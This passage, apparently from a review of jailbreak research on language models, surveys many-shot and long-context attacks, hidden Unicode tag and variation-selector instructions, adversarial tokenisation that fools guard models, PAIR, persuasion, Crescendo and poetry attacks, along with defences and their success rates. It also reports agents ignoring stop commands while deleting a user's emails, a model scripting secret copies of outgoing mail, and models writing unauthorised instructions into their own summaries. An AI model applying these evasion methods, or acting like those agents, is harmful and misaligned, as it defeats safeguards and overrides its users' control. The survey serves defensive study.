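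SafeEnd also reduced the attack's success rate from 39.5% to 3.5% on Qwen 2.5 7B, from 10.2% to 4.5% on GPT-4o and from 10.5% to 4.2% on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The paper is inconsistent about how many bad examples produced some of these starting figures, giving both 32 and 64 for Llama's 63.5%. The defence stayed effective with up to 256 bad examples. With it, Llama's average score on seven tests of ordinary ability fell only slightly, from 33.9 to 33.6, and the share of harmless prompts the model wrongly refused in one test rose from 9.0% to 9.2%.

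Chen and colleagues arrived at this defence by treating the examples as a form of learning during the forward pass, the computation that turns a prompt into the next token. Fine-tuning a model on a harmful answer changes its weights slightly in the direction that makes the answer more likely. According to their theory, reading the same answer in a prompt has a similar effect on the model's internal state, even though the weights stay the same. For small changes, they write the shift as

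Δ*Z* ≈ −(*η*/*N*) · Σ ∇*Z* · ∇*L*ᵢ

*Z* is the model's internal representation of the request, *N* is the number of examples, and *η* is the size of the learning step. *L*ᵢ measures how unlikely the harmful answer in example *i* is under the model, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the weights. The refusal at the end is supposed to add a shift in the opposite direction.

The measurements support part of this account. The researchers gave two models a fixed harmful request after 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 bad examples and recorded each model's internal state at the request's last token. As the number of examples grew, the state moved steadily from the region typical of harmful requests to the region typical of harmless ones.

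The theory is less convincing. The formula assumes that the examples act like a training step, then describes what such a step would do. It also averages over the examples, so unless *η* grows with *N*, it doesn't explain why more examples make the attack stronger. The appended refusal can't shift the representation of the request, because tokens receive no information from later ones. A simpler explanation for the position results is that the refusal is the last text the model processes before it answers.

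### Long prompts without bad examples

Adding harmful examples also lengthens the prompt, and some researchers think the length accounts for most of the attack's success. In *What Really Matters in Many-Shot Attacks?*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025) filled prompts of up to 128,000 tokens with different kinds of text and ended each with one of 50 clearly harmful questions. They tested open models from the Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen 2.5 families.

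For a given total length, a few long harmful exchanges weakened refusals about as much as many short ones. Harmless exchanges worked about as well as harmful ones, and often better on the Llama models. Ordinary prose, a single repeated exchange, and "lorem ipsum" dummy text also weakened refusals.

Most of these prompts, however, began with an instruction that gave the model a malicious role. With a harmless instruction, the models mostly resisted until the prompt approached its maximum length. With question-and-answer examples, attack success typically peaked early, at 512 to 1,024 tokens, then fell and rose again near the limit.

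Before instruction training, harmful examples raised the attack's success rate on Llama 3.1 8B and harmless ones did not, as Anil and colleagues would expect. After instruction training, the model was more resistant to harmful examples but less resistant to harmless ones. Meta had included many-shot attacks in the model's safety training, so the model may have learned to resist long runs of harmful answers without learning to refuse consistently after other long texts.

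In *Jailbreaking in the Haystack*, Shah, Wu and colleagues (2025) left out the malicious role. They placed each of 80 requests from HarmBench, another standard collection, before a long, harmless text on a related subject. A small language model wrote the text, which did not contain the answer to the request. The table compares this method with the plain request and with many-shot jailbreaking.

| Model | Plain request | Harmless related text | Harmful examples |
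|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 23.7% | 58.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 23.7% | 42.5% | 22.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 58% | 54.5% | 12.5% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 23% | 28.8% | 50.0% |

Ma and colleagues point out that the plain requests succeed fairly often partly because HarmBench includes requests for copyrighted text, which most models don't refuse. With longer text, Mistral refused less often but also gave slightly fewer harmful answers. It had apparently become more likely to attempt the task but worse at it.

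Shah and colleagues then varied the position of the request within 20,000 tokens of text. On Llama, the attack worked best when the request was at the start and steadily less well as the request moved towards the end. On Qwen, a request in the middle led to the fewest refusals but also the fewest harmful answers, probably because the model often overlooked it. The researchers recommend that applications put the user's request after any long document.

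They also asked whether an attacker should spend a fixed budget on more attempts or on longer prompts. If the budget is *B* tokens, the request takes 100 and the harmless text takes *L*, the number of attempts is

*N* = *B* / (100 + *L*)

With 10,000 tokens, an attacker could send the plain request 100 times, or send it about nine times with 1,000 tokens of added text each time. The nine longer attempts were more likely to succeed at least once. With 50,000 tokens, the best choice was about five attempts with 10,000 tokens of added text each. This doesn't count the work of writing the text, which the attacker can reuse.

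The paper calls length itself a primary cause, but in one of its own controls, unrelated web-page code of the same length had a much smaller effect on Llama. Kim and colleagues did get results with meaningless text, but mostly after giving the model a malicious role. Anil and colleagues' attempt with examples about discrimination failed, and harmful examples worked much better than harmless text on Gemini 2.0 Flash. Both results also suggest that length alone is not the cause.

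The evidence best fits two separate effects. Bad examples teach the model a pattern, which training can partly counteract. Long text of any kind can also weaken refusals, and how much depends on the model, the subject and the request's position in the text. Shah and colleagues suggest that in most safety training examples a refusal immediately follows the harmful request, so a request followed by thousands of other words is unfamiliar. That would be another case of Wei and colleagues' mismatched generalisation. A model's own reasoning also comes between the request and the answer, so very long reasoning might weaken refusals in the same way, but these experiments didn't test that separately.

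Agents build up long histories during normal work. In a test with a GPT-4o agent controlling a web browser, harmful tasks succeeded more often when they came at the start of the prompt than at the end. Shah and colleagues also report, without giving numbers, that OpenAI's o3 was more likely to carry out a harmful task in the middle of a long series of actions than when asked directly.

### Instructions lost in a summary

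Agents can also lose an instruction when the software summarises their history to save space, a step developers call compaction. According to *Context Loss and How to Prevent It* (2025), instructions given in chat at the start of a long session are the most likely to disappear. System text, recent messages and instructions in a file that the software reloads for each session normally survive.

In February 2026, the AI agent OpenClaw deleted more than 200 emails from the inbox of Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta Superintelligence Labs, according to TechBriefly's *OpenClaw AI agent ignores instructions wipes 200 emails for Meta director* (2026). Yue had told the agent to look through her inbox and suggest what to archive or delete, but to do nothing until she approved. This had worked for weeks on a small test inbox before she connected her real one. In a post that Willison quotes,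 Yue explained that the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and that "it lost my original instruction".

This was an accident rather than an attack, since nobody had planted text in the inbox and the agent was doing a version of the job it had been given. The explanation is Yue's own and covers only how the deletions began. Screenshots show that the agent carried on while she told it three times within three minutes to stop, and those messages were too recent for a summary to have lost them. She had to run to her computer to stop it. An attacker could in principle cause the same failure on purpose by sending an agent enough text to trigger compaction. A rule in the email software that blocks deletion without the user's approval would prevent both accidental and deliberate deletions, because it doesn't depend on what remains in the model's context.

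An accurate summary doesn't guarantee that an agent will stay on task either. *Agent baut nach Compaction heimliche Mail-Kopie* (Cornelißen, 2026) describes an incident that OpenAI disclosed in November 2026. During a training run in October, an internal research model was writing a document about health and fitness priorities. After compaction, the summary still described that task correctly, but the agent started looking for a script about vehicle costs that nobody had mentioned. When it couldn't find the script, it assumed a colleague had reset the system, and wrote scripts that would secretly copy outgoing emails to an outside address. The scripts never ran, and OpenAI's automated monitoring caught the incident.

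The summary can also introduce bad instructions. In September, OpenAI disclosed that some models in training had written unauthorised instructions into the summaries they would later work from, as Popular AI (2026) reported in *OpenAI's models wrote instructions to their future selves*.

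## One text, several tokenisations: invisible characters and guard models

Unicode, the standard that computers use for text, gives each character its own number, and the tokenizer receives these numbers. Some characters with different numbers look the same, and others are invisible, so two prompts that look identical to a person checking them can reach a model as different tokens.

Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues (2021), in *Bad Characters*, tested four changes of this kind.

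| Change | What a person sees | What the model receives |
|---|---|---|
| Invisible character | Nothing | An extra character, which can break a word in two |
| Lookalike | The usual letter | A letter from another alphabet, such as the Cyrillic "А" for the Latin "A" |
| Reordering | The usual order | Letters in a different order, plus control characters that tell the screen how to rearrange them |
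| Deletion | Nothing | An extra letter and a backspace |

They attacked translation systems and text classifiers, since chatbots like today's did not exist yet. A program tried small changes and kept the most damaging ones, judging them only by the system's outputs. In one task, a Facebook model had to label whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. With five changes, the model gave the label the attacker wanted in up to 80.0% of cases. A third of the cases would have succeeded without any changes, because one of the three target labels was always correct. Lookalikes, reorderings and deletions also cut the performance of IBM's detector for abusive comments by up to 75%.

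Invisible characters had no effect on IBM's detector or on two of the other models. Boucher and colleagues suggest that these models' tokenizers discarded the characters, or that the models learned to handle them during training. But sentences altered to attack Google's translation service also worked against Microsoft's, and vice versa.

Two months before these experiments, *Fall of Giants* (2021) used invisible characters against commercial text services. It also describes a 2018 phishing campaign that hid them in web addresses to get past the filters in Microsoft's Office 365. *Johnny Still Receives Spam SMS* (2026) reports that text messages with invisible and lookalike characters arrived intact and looked the same on Android phones and iPhones.

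Boucher and colleagues' most general defence turns the input into an image and reads it back with character-recognition software, so the model gets only what a person would see. On a translation model, this stopped every attack that used invisible characters, reorderings or deletions, and most attacks that used lookalike characters. It also lowered the model's score on unaltered text by 6.2%, because the software sometimes misread the text.

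### Hidden text that a model can read

In 2021, the extra characters mostly acted as noise. Many tokenizers replaced every character outside their vocabulary with the same "unknown" token, so an attacker couldn't use such characters to send a message. A byte-level tokenizer like GPT-2's keeps these characters distinct, and a large model can learn what they stand for.

Unicode contains a little-used set of characters called tags, which duplicate the basic English letters, digits and punctuation marks but are invisible in almost every font. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), security researchers have documented since 2024 that several leading models read text written in tags and follow instructions in it. Hiding instructions this way is known as the "ASCII Smuggler" technique. The paper itself is about a harmless use, in which a teacher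 hides text in an assignment to catch students who paste it into a chatbot.

In *Reverse CAPTCHA*, Graves (2026) measured how often models obey hidden text. He asked five models 30 trivia questions, each with an invisible instruction to give a particular wrong answer. The instruction was written either in Unicode tag characters or in a code made of two other invisible characters. He tested each model with and without a tool for running Python. Some prompts also mentioned the hidden text or explained how to decode it.

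Without hints or Python, no model followed the instructions more than 1.1% of the time. With Python alone, the rate ranged from 0% to 11%, depending on the model and the code. With both hints and Python, Claude Opus 4 followed every neutrally worded instruction in tags, while GPT-5.2 followed almost none of those but about 70% of those in the other code. GPT-4o mini hardly ever followed the instructions.

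Graves attributes such differences to the companies' tokenizers and training data, which he says lead Anthropic's models to favour tags and OpenAI's to favour the other code. He did not examine the tokenizers, and Claude Haiku 4.5 doesn't fit the pattern, since it followed instructions in the other code slightly more often than in tags (27.5% against 22.5%). When a model can run Python, it usually writes a short program to decode the text, so the tokenizer only has to keep the characters distinguishable. The attack then resembles one that uses Base64 or a cipher, except that the encoded text is invisible to people.

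The high figures are also less applicable to real attacks because the hints came in the operator's instructions, which an attacker who controls only a web page can't edit. The attacker could write the decoding rules on the page, but then they would be visible. Still, even a rate of a few per cent would matter for an agent that can run programs, since it may read thousands of pages. Graves recounts that in August 2024 the security researcher Johann Rehberger demonstrated the risk in a real product, Microsoft's Copilot, where hidden tags could help an attacker extract personal information through concealed links.

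### Invisible suffixes made of variation selectors

A variation selector is an invisible character that changes how the character before it looks, for instance by turning a plain tick into a coloured emoji. Unicode has 256 of them. They have no visible effect after an ordinary letter, but the tokenizer still encodes each one, usually as a fixed group of three or four tokens.

*Imperceptible Jailbreaking against Large Language Models* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) builds an adversarial suffix from invisible characters. As with GCG, an automated search chose the characters that made the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing. The researchers tested 50 harmful requests on four open models and counted a success only if GPT-4 gave the answer the highest harmfulness score.

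| Model | Plain request | Random selectors | Selectors found by search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0% | 16% | 100% |
| Llama 2 7B | 0% | 2% | 98% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 80% |
| Mistral 7B | 12% | 28% | 100% |

The middle column is a useful control. Arbitrary invisible characters weakened refusals a little on Vicuna and Mistral and hardly at all on the Llama models, so most of the effect came from the particular selectors used. This suggests that the attack depends strongly on the tokens those selectors produce. Trying the same suffixes on a model with a different tokenizer would be a firmer test.

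The last column makes the attack look somewhat stronger than it is. Gao and colleagues fitted the suffixes to individual requests, allowed repeated attempts, and needed the model's probabilities to run the search. The suffixes were also at least 800 selectors long, so a program that counts invisible characters would detect them even though a person would not.

### Why software can't just delete them

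A defence that removes all invisible characters before the text reaches the model would also damage legitimate text. Several Indian scripts need invisible joiners to combine letters correctly, and many emoji consist of two or more emoji linked by a joiner. Graves therefore recommends removing tag characters and suspicious sequences instead of whole categories of characters.

Lookalikes need other tools, and *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026) describes the standard ones in a study of invisible watermarks, which the same clean-up can destroy. Normalisation gives different encodings of the same character a single form. Mixed-script detection finds words that combine alphabets, such as an English word with one Cyrillic letter. A "skeleton mapping" converts lookalikes to a shared form, but it would also change letters in genuine Russian text, so it is probably better suited to a filter than to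 the model's own input.

### The same characters, cut differently

All of these attacks change the characters, even if the change is invisible. Geh and colleagues instead changed only where the text is split into tokens. Llama 3's tokenizer always splits "penguin" into p + enguin, but peng + uin spells the same word with tokens from the same vocabulary.

A text of *n* characters has *n* − 1 places for a cut, so it has at most

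2^(*n*−1)

tokenisations. The real number is lower, because every piece must be in the vocabulary. The toy tokenizer built from "hug", "pug" and the other short words can spell "hugs" in only three ways (h + u + g + s, h + ug + s and hug + s), although the limit for four letters is eight. For a sentence of 60 characters, the limit is about 6 × 10^17.

The word "cat" with a space in front also has four characters. If the vocabulary contains every possible piece, there are eight ways to split this string into tokens. In the table, ␣ stands for the space, and the canonical form is assumed to be a single token.

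| Tokens | Ways to cut the word | Distance from the canonical form |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | ␣cat | 0 |
| 2 | ␣·cat, ␣c·at, ␣ca·t | 2 |
| 3 | ␣·c·at, ␣·ca·t, ␣c·a·t | 3 |
| 4 | ␣·c·a·t | 4 |

The distance is the minimum number of token insertions needed to turn the canonical sequence into the new one; deletions are not counted. For example, peng + uin is at distance 2 from p + enguin. No tokenisation can be at distance 1 from ␣cat, because splitting a single token produces at least two new ones. In longer texts, most tokenisations lie in the middle of the range, at a distance of about half the number of characters.

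### How meaning fades

Models normally see only canonical sequences in training, so any other sequence might make their answers worse. Geh and colleagues tested this on small versions of Llama 3, Gemma 2 and OLMo 2, using 15 multiple-choice questions at three levels of difficulty. An easy question asked for the capital of France, and a hard one for the capital of the Brazilian state of Acre. At each distance, they sampled 128 tokenisations and measured how often the model gave the correct answer the highest probability of the four options.

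Accuracy fell gradually as the token sequences moved further from the canonical one, with no sudden drop. Sequences close to the canonical one worked nearly as well. Fifteen questions are too few for precise figures, but other work supports the finding. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Broken Tokens?* that models depend less on their tokenizer than researchers had believed. GlitchPatch also relies on models tolerating non-canonical tokenisations.

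Geh and colleagues then repeated the experiment with one harmful request and measured how fully the models answered it. The canonical form generally scored lowest. Llama 3's score rose with distance from the canonical form and then fell, while OLMo 2's seemed to keep rising. This is the same trade-off as with encoded requests. Llama 3's refusals apparently weakened before its understanding of the request did. OLMo 2 may have kept the meaning better.

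### Scores on harmful requests

Choosing tokenisations at random is an inefficient attack, so Geh and colleagues wrote a program that repeatedly makes small changes to the tokenisation and keeps whichever version makes the model most likely to begin its reply by agreeing. They compared it with other methods on the AdvBench requests. The table gives average StrongREJECT scores, where a higher number means a fuller answer.

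| Method | Llama 3 | Gemma 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canonical request | .023 | .020 | .015 |
| GCG suffix | .073 | .170 | .044 |
| AutoDAN | .060 | .429 | .239 |
| Fixed misleading template | .022 | .109 | .447 |
| Adversarial tokenisation | .275 | .150 | .214 |
| AutoDAN and adversarial tokenisation | .099 | .390 | .670 |

(This AutoDAN evolves text around the request by trial and error. It shares only its name with the gradient search of 2023.)

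Adversarial tokenisation was the best single method only on Llama 3. On Gemma 2 it did slightly worse than GCG and much worse than AutoDAN, and on OLMo 2 the fixed template scored twice as high. It was often more useful when added to another method. On OLMo 2, for example, it raised AutoDAN's score from .239 to .670.

On Llama 3, however, combining the methods scored lower than adversarial tokenisation alone. Geh and colleagues think that Llama 3's safety training may have included known jailbreaks. If so, the model could detect a familiar jailbreak wrapped around a request, even when the request itself was tokenised unusually.

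The first and fifth rows show most clearly what these attacks depend on. The text of the request is identical in both, so the rise from .023 to .275 can only come from the tokens. Comparisons between models with different tokenizers never isolate the cause as clearly. This attack would be impossible against a byte-level model, which has only one sequence for each text, but invisible characters and lookalikes would still reach it as different bytes.

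### Why understanding spreads further than refusal

A model can understand a sequence well enough to answer but not well enough to refuse, which Geh and colleagues attribute to differences in the amount of training. The main training run covers vast amounts of text, so the meaning of a word spreads to many of the pieces that can spell it. Safety training uses far less data and makes a smaller adjustment, which may not reach those other spellings. This is another case of what Wei and colleagues call mismatched generalisation, but here the attacker needs no code or foreign language.

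Zheng and colleagues find that models appear to read an unusual tokenisation as if it contained spelling mistakes. Before chat training, models imitate the supposed mistakes and drift into nonsense, but after it they keep writing fluently. Chat training may therefore make a model better at answering an unusually tokenised request without making it any better at refusing one.

The lack of safety training on unusual tokenisations may also explain why Jain and colleagues' random re-splitting made Vicuna slightly more willing to answer plain harmful requests.

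Li, Liu and Wu provided more direct evidence in July 2026. They found no deliberately broken-up words in three public safety-training datasets. They then altered the characters of harmful requests so that the tokenizer would split the words most likely to trigger a refusal. Across five small open models, this stopped the model from starting with a refusal for 80–100% of the HarmBench requests it had previously refused. Only 48% of the responses that no longer started with a refusal were harmful, ranging from 29% to 65% across models. Judging the attack by the first token alone would have made it look about twice as effective as it was.

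Geh and colleagues argue that developers may have to build safety into the main training run. Adding broken-up words to safety training would be cheaper, but the history of Base64 suggests that this would mostly protect against the forms developers had thought to include.

### Who can submit raw tokens

Pure adversarial tokenisation works only if the attacker can give the model a sequence of tokens directly. Most services accept only text and run their own tokenizer on it, which undoes any unusual cuts. SpecterOps' *Tokenization Confusion* (2025) notes that security testers work through web forms and programming interfaces, so they can't submit individual tokens. Searching for an adversarial tokenisation also requires the model's probabilities, which many companies don't reveal.

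Anyone can run open-weight models without these restrictions, but someone with the weights can also train the refusals away, so the attack adds little there. It matters most in practice for services that accept token IDs directly, a feature some customers want for fine-tuning and similar work.

Such a service can protect itself by converting the tokens to text and back. The model then receives the canonical sequence, which safety training covered, no matter how the attacker split the text. According to Geh and colleagues, this solves the problem completely only if tokens and strings match one to one, because otherwise the conversion loses information. They found 8,381 pairs of tokens that convert to the same string in Gemma 2, 121,995 in OLMo 2 and 309,862 in Llama 3.

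Those numbers are probably less serious than they sound. Software often shows every incomplete piece of a character as the same replacement symbol, so just 700 such tokens would form almost 245,000 matching pairs. The lost information could damage an honest user's input, but it wouldn't restore the attacker's token boundaries, since the tokenizer always produces canonical output.

The larger gap is text whose characters have changed. If somebody puts an invisible character in the middle of "penguin", the tokenizer splits the word around it. That split is the canonical one for the altered text, so converting the tokens to text and back changes nothing. The software has to clean up the characters before tokenising, and even then it won't catch an ordinary misspelling.

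### Guard models have tokenizers too

Many chatbots have a guard model that checks each request first. Geh and colleagues gave the tokenisations that had worked on Llama 3 and Gemma 2 to two guard models with the same tokenizers. The table shows the share of harmful requests that each guard model passed as safe. Malicious and MasterKey are two further collections of harmful requests.

| Requests | Llama Guard, canonical | Llama Guard, adversarial | ShieldGemma, canonical | ShieldGemma, adversarial |
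|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvBench | 3.3% | 16.2% | 53.3% | 63.3% |
| Malicious | 9.0% | 16.0% | 79.0% | 86.0% |
| MasterKey | 33.3% | 55.6% | 80.0% | 86.7% |

ShieldGemma missed most of the requests even in their normal form, so its results are weak evidence about the effect of tokenisation. The effect is clearer for Llama Guard, which missed about five times as many AdvBench requests when they were tokenised differently. The researchers did not search for tokenisations that would fool the guard models, so a dedicated attack might succeed more often.

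This attack requires a shared tokenizer. A guard model with a different vocabulary couldn't interpret the token numbers, so the software would have to send it text, which it would tokenise in the normal way. Using a guard model from a different family, or passing the guard text instead of token numbers, would remove this particular weakness.

Small respellings can also mislead guard models, because they can split a suspicious word into harmless-looking pieces while the chatbot behind the guard can still interpret it. The attacker can send them as normal text, without access to tokens. Whether they work depends largely on the guard's tokenizer. Guard models that use BPE or WordPiece, a similar method common in older classifiers, are vulnerable, while those that use Unigram resist. BPE joins pairs in a fixed order and WordPiece takes the longest piece it can match from the left, so a small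 change can alter how the rest of the word is split. Unigram compares complete ways of splitting the text and chooses the most probable, which is more likely to keep the suspicious word whole.

This is one of the few cases where an outsider can predict from the tokenizer type whether an attack will work. A developer might therefore be able to fix the weakness by choosing a guard model with a Unigram tokenizer, even if the chatbot uses BPE.

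### Counting characters per token

The tendency of unusual text to break into small pieces can also help defenders. Zychlinski and Kainan (2025), in *Broken-Token*, propose a filter that needs no model at all, only a tokenizer. It computes

characters per token = number of characters / number of tokens

and flags the prompt if the result is too low. Encoded text rarely contains the common strings for which BPE has long tokens. In one example, GPT-4o's tokenizer cut an English text of 613 characters into 128 tokens, or 4.8 characters per token. The same text in a Caesar cipher took 294 tokens, or 2.1 characters each. The best threshold for that tokenizer was 2.92.

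The test used about 20,000 English prompts, each encoded in five ways: Base64, binary, a Caesar cipher, leetspeak and reversed spelling. With four different tokenizers, the filter sorted 99.7% to 99.9% of the prompts correctly. It worked on pieces as short as about three tokens. For prompts that are only partly encoded, a version of the filter checks a few tokens at a time.

Accuracy is a slightly misleading measure here because five-sixths of the test prompts were encoded. With GPT-4o's tokenizer, the filter made roughly 240 errors on 121,660 prompts. If all of them were false alarms, the filter would have wrongly flagged a little over 1% of the normal prompts. That would still be far below the 6% of harmless instructions that Jain and colleagues' perplexity filter flagged, although the two studies used different prompts. Zychlinski and Kainan also chose the threshold that worked best on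 their own data, so new prompts might produce more errors.

The serious false alarms come from other languages. A Chinese character often needs a token of its own, and Arabic also gives low values, so the filter confuses normal text in these languages with encoded English. The researchers' solution is to add GPT-2's tokenizer as a second check. It usually cuts a Chinese or Arabic character into several incomplete tokens. If the software turns each token into text separately and adds up the lengths, the total is greater than the length of the original:

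total length of the separate tokens / length of the text > 1

For encoded English, the ratio is exactly 1, so the filter can tell the two apart. The check doesn't show whether a Chinese or Arabic text is itself encoded. Zychlinski and Kainan leave that case aside because they know of little evidence that such attacks succeed.

The second check may also exempt prompts that contain a long run of variation selectors, because GPT-2's tokenizer would split the selectors into incomplete tokens, which could make the prompt look like foreign text. Without the exemption, the filter should catch such a run easily, since each selector uses three or four tokens and the average number of characters per token drops far below 1. Removing unneeded invisible characters before applying the filter would avoid this problem.

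## Attacks through meaning, images and sound

A filter that counts characters per token can't detect an attack written in ordinary sentences. *Jailbreaking Black Box Large Language Models in Twenty Queries* (Chao, Robey and colleagues, 2023) distinguished two kinds of jailbreak. A token-level jailbreak is a string that a program finds by searching over tokens, such as a GCG suffix. A prompt-level jailbreak is a readable message that works through its meaning, for instance by giving the model a role to play. At the time, people mostly wrote prompt-level jailbreaks by hand, which took effort and imagination. GCG ran automatically, but it needed the model's weights and, in the paper's comparison, about 256,000 queries per request.

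### One model writes prompts for another

Chao and colleagues automated the writing of readable jailbreak prompts with a method called Prompt Automatic Iterative Refinement (PAIR). One language model (the attacker) writes a prompt, another (the target) answers it, and a third judges whether the answer is a jailbreak. If it isn't, the attacker receives the prompt, the answer and the verdict, explains what to improve, and writes a new prompt. The attacker's context contains all its earlier attempts, but each prompt starts a new conversation with the target.

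The researchers instructed the attacker to use role-play, logical argument or an appeal to authority. They ran 30 of these exchanges in parallel, with at most three prompts in each, so PAIR never sent more than 90 prompts for one request. Longer exchanges added little because most successes came on the first or second prompt. Role-play alone could account for 82 of the 88 requests that PAIR got Vicuna to answer.

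On Vicuna, PAIR needed an average of ten prompts per success, which took 34 seconds and cost less than three cents. GCG took almost two hours on specialised hardware. The table shows the share of 100 harmful requests that the models answered under each attack, with and without a perplexity filter. The GCG suffixes used on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 came from Vicuna.

| Target | PAIR | PAIR, filtered | GCG | GCG, filtered |
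|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 88% | 81% | 56% | 3% |
| GPT-3.5 | 51% | 17% | 57% | 1% |
| GPT-4 | 48% | 40% | 4% | 0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 4% | 3% | 2% | 0% |

PAIR also succeeded on 73% of requests to Gemini Pro, but on only 3% and 0% of those to two Claude models. The true rates may be higher. The judge, Llama Guard, rarely labeled a harmless answer a jailbreak, but in a trial on 100 answers it missed 47% of the jailbreaks that human experts identified.

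These results show most of why readable prompts became more attractive than strange strings. Readable prompts need no access to the weights, so an attacker can use them directly on a commercial chatbot. They usually get past a perplexity filter, although the drop from 51% to 17% on GPT-3.5 shows that some are still unusual enough for a strict filter to catch. They also transfer fairly well, and prompts that had worked on Vicuna succeeded 27% of the time on GPT-4 and 25% on Gemini Pro, compared with 4% on each for GCG suffixes. On GPT-3.5, the suffixes did slightly better (57% against 52%). Chao and colleagues think readable prompts transfer because they exploit weaknesses that models share after training on similar text.

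### Persuasion

*How Johnny Can Persuade LLMs to Jailbreak Them* (Zeng, Lin and colleagues, 2024) takes its methods from research on how people persuade one another. It lists 40 techniques from psychology, marketing and related fields, including flattery, expert endorsement and threats. Its harmless example of a logical appeal turns "Please quit smoking" into a short argument about disease and the minutes of life lost to each cigarette.

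The researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to rewrite harmful requests with any chosen technique. They first tried 33,600 rewritten prompts on the ordinary GPT-3.5, which had refused all the original requests. Logical appeals and endorsements by authorities worked more than 60% of the time for some subjects, while threats did badly. The best technique varied with the subject, so a developer couldn't fix the problem by blocking one or two techniques.

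In a second test, the program tried the techniques in turn on each of 50 AdvBench requests until one worked. Each round could use up to 40 prompts, so ten rounds allowed up to 400 attempts per request. After ten rounds, Llama 2 7B had answered 92% of the requests, GPT-3.5 94% and GPT-4 92%. After three rounds, the rates were 68%, 86% and 88%, and neither of the Claude models tested had answered any. GPT-4 complied sooner than GPT-3.5, which Zeng and colleagues attribute to its better understanding of persuasive language.

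They also tried the random re-splitting that Jain and colleagues had used against GCG.

| Treatment of the prompt | Llama 2 7B | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 94% | 92% |
| Re-split tokens | 24% | 62% | 76% |
| Paraphrase | 34% | 58% | 60% |

The drop on Llama 2 is surprising because nobody had fitted these prompts to its tokens. Zeng and colleagues suggest that weaker models have more trouble understanding altered text. Chance may also contribute, since the researchers re-tested prompts that had already succeeded, and some might have failed on a second try anyway. Both explanations could also apply to GCG suffixes, so a drop after re-splitting is weaker evidence that they depend on the tokenizer than it seems.

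### Crescendo

Russinovich, Salem and Eldan (2024), in *Great, Now Write an Article About That*, introduce Crescendo, an attack spread over a whole conversation. It opens with a harmless general question. Each later message asks for slightly more and refers to what the model has just written, so the user hardly has to mention the real aim. The researchers compare it to the foot-in-the-door technique, in which agreeing to a small favour makes people more likely to agree to a larger one.

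The researchers studied one mild example in detail, in which three messages led Llama 2 70B to write a paragraph containing a swear word. The first message asked about the history of swearing in English, the second asked about the history of that word, and the third asked for a paragraph using "it". To estimate how likely the model was to comply, they compared the probabilities that its reply would begin with "Sure" or with "I", which usually starts a refusal.

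| Messages sent | Chance of complying with the last one |
|---|---|
| Second only | 36.2% |
| First and second | 99.99% |
| Second and third | 17.3% |
| All three | 99.9% |
| All three, but the third identifies the word | under 1% |

In the last two rows, the user requests the same paragraph after the same conversation. The results differed greatly depending on whether the user identified the word or only referred back to it. The model could evidently work out what "it" meant, and it is hard to see how the tokenizer could explain the difference. However, this was only one example, and the start of a reply is only a rough guide to the rest.

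In the automated version, GPT-4 writes the messages. A conversation lasts up to ten rounds. If the target refuses, the program deletes the refused message from the history and tries another wording, up to ten times. The researchers ran each method ten times on 50 AdvBench requests, with GPT-4 as the judge. The table gives the average success rate and the share of requests that succeeded at least once.

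| Method | GPT-4, average | GPT-4, any of ten | Gemini Pro, average | Gemini Pro, any of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crescendo | 56.2% | 98% | 82.6% | 100% |
| PAIR | 40.0% | 76% | 33.0% | 80% |
| Many-shot jailbreaking | 37.0% | 86% | 35.4% | 88% |

The comparison probably understates how effective many-shot jailbreaking is, because Russinovich and colleagues had to recreate the attack with examples from another dataset and limit it to 100 of them.

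Crescendo needs the conversation to stay in the context window. *Building Safe GenAI Applications* (2025) argues that models with short windows, or no memory of the conversation, resist it better. But the window can be fairly small, since ten exchanges as long as those with the cooking chatbot would fit into the window of a model from early 2023.

A defence that works on single messages may not work on a conversation. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) examined a model with "circuit breakers", which disrupt its internal activity when it starts to produce harmful text. Earlier work reported that unfamiliar single-message attacks succeeded against this defence 3.8% of the time on average. An automated judge scored 54.2% of attempts with Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, as successful. The judge wasn't always reliable, so the researchers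 also ran five attacks by hand to confirm that the method worked.

### Harmful requests in verse

For *Adversarial Poetry as a Universal Single-Turn Jailbreak Mechanism in Large Language Models* (2025), Bisconti, Prandi and colleagues wrote 20 short poems in English and Italian, each ending in a harmful instruction. Their harmless sample poem describes a baker's oven and ends by asking how to make a layered cake. They sent each of the 20 poems once to 25 models from nine companies, and 62% of the answers were unsafe.

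The 20 poems had no prose versions for comparison, so the researchers also used DeepSeek-R1 to turn 1,200 standard harmful prompts into verse. The table shows the share of unsafe answers for some of the companies.

| Company | Prose | Verse |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 9.9% | 72.0% |
| Google | 8.9% | 65.8% |
| Meta | 8.3% | 46.5% |
| xAI | 11.9% | 35.0% |
| OpenAI | 1.8% | 8.7% |
| Anthropic | 2.1% | 5.2% |
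| All 25 models | 8.1% | 43.1% |

"Universal" is too strong a word, because Claude Haiku 4.5 gave fewer unsafe answers to requests in verse (0.6%) than in prose (2.3%). The definition of "unsafe" was also broad, since it could include willing engagement with a harmful request even if the answer gave no useful help. Three language models judged the answers by majority vote. They applied the same definition to verse and prose, so it can't easily explain the increase in other models.

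Smaller models from the same company tended to refuse more often. Of the 20 original poems, GPT-5 answered two unsafely, GPT-5 mini one and GPT-5 nano none. These differences are tiny, but the order was the same on the 1,200 prompts, where the rates of unsafe answers were 6.1%, 3.7% and 1.5%. Bisconti and colleagues suggest that smaller models may fail to understand the metaphors. That would resemble the early Base64 results, where GPT-3.5 was safer than GPT-4 only because it couldn't decode the request.

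The study doesn't show which part of a poem weakens refusals. It could be the metaphors, the rhythm or the small story that leads up to the instruction. DeepSeek-R1 may also have made some requests vaguer while rewriting them. Having the same model rewrite each prompt in new prose would have helped separate these effects. Unusual tokens are an unlikely cause, since the poems use ordinary words.

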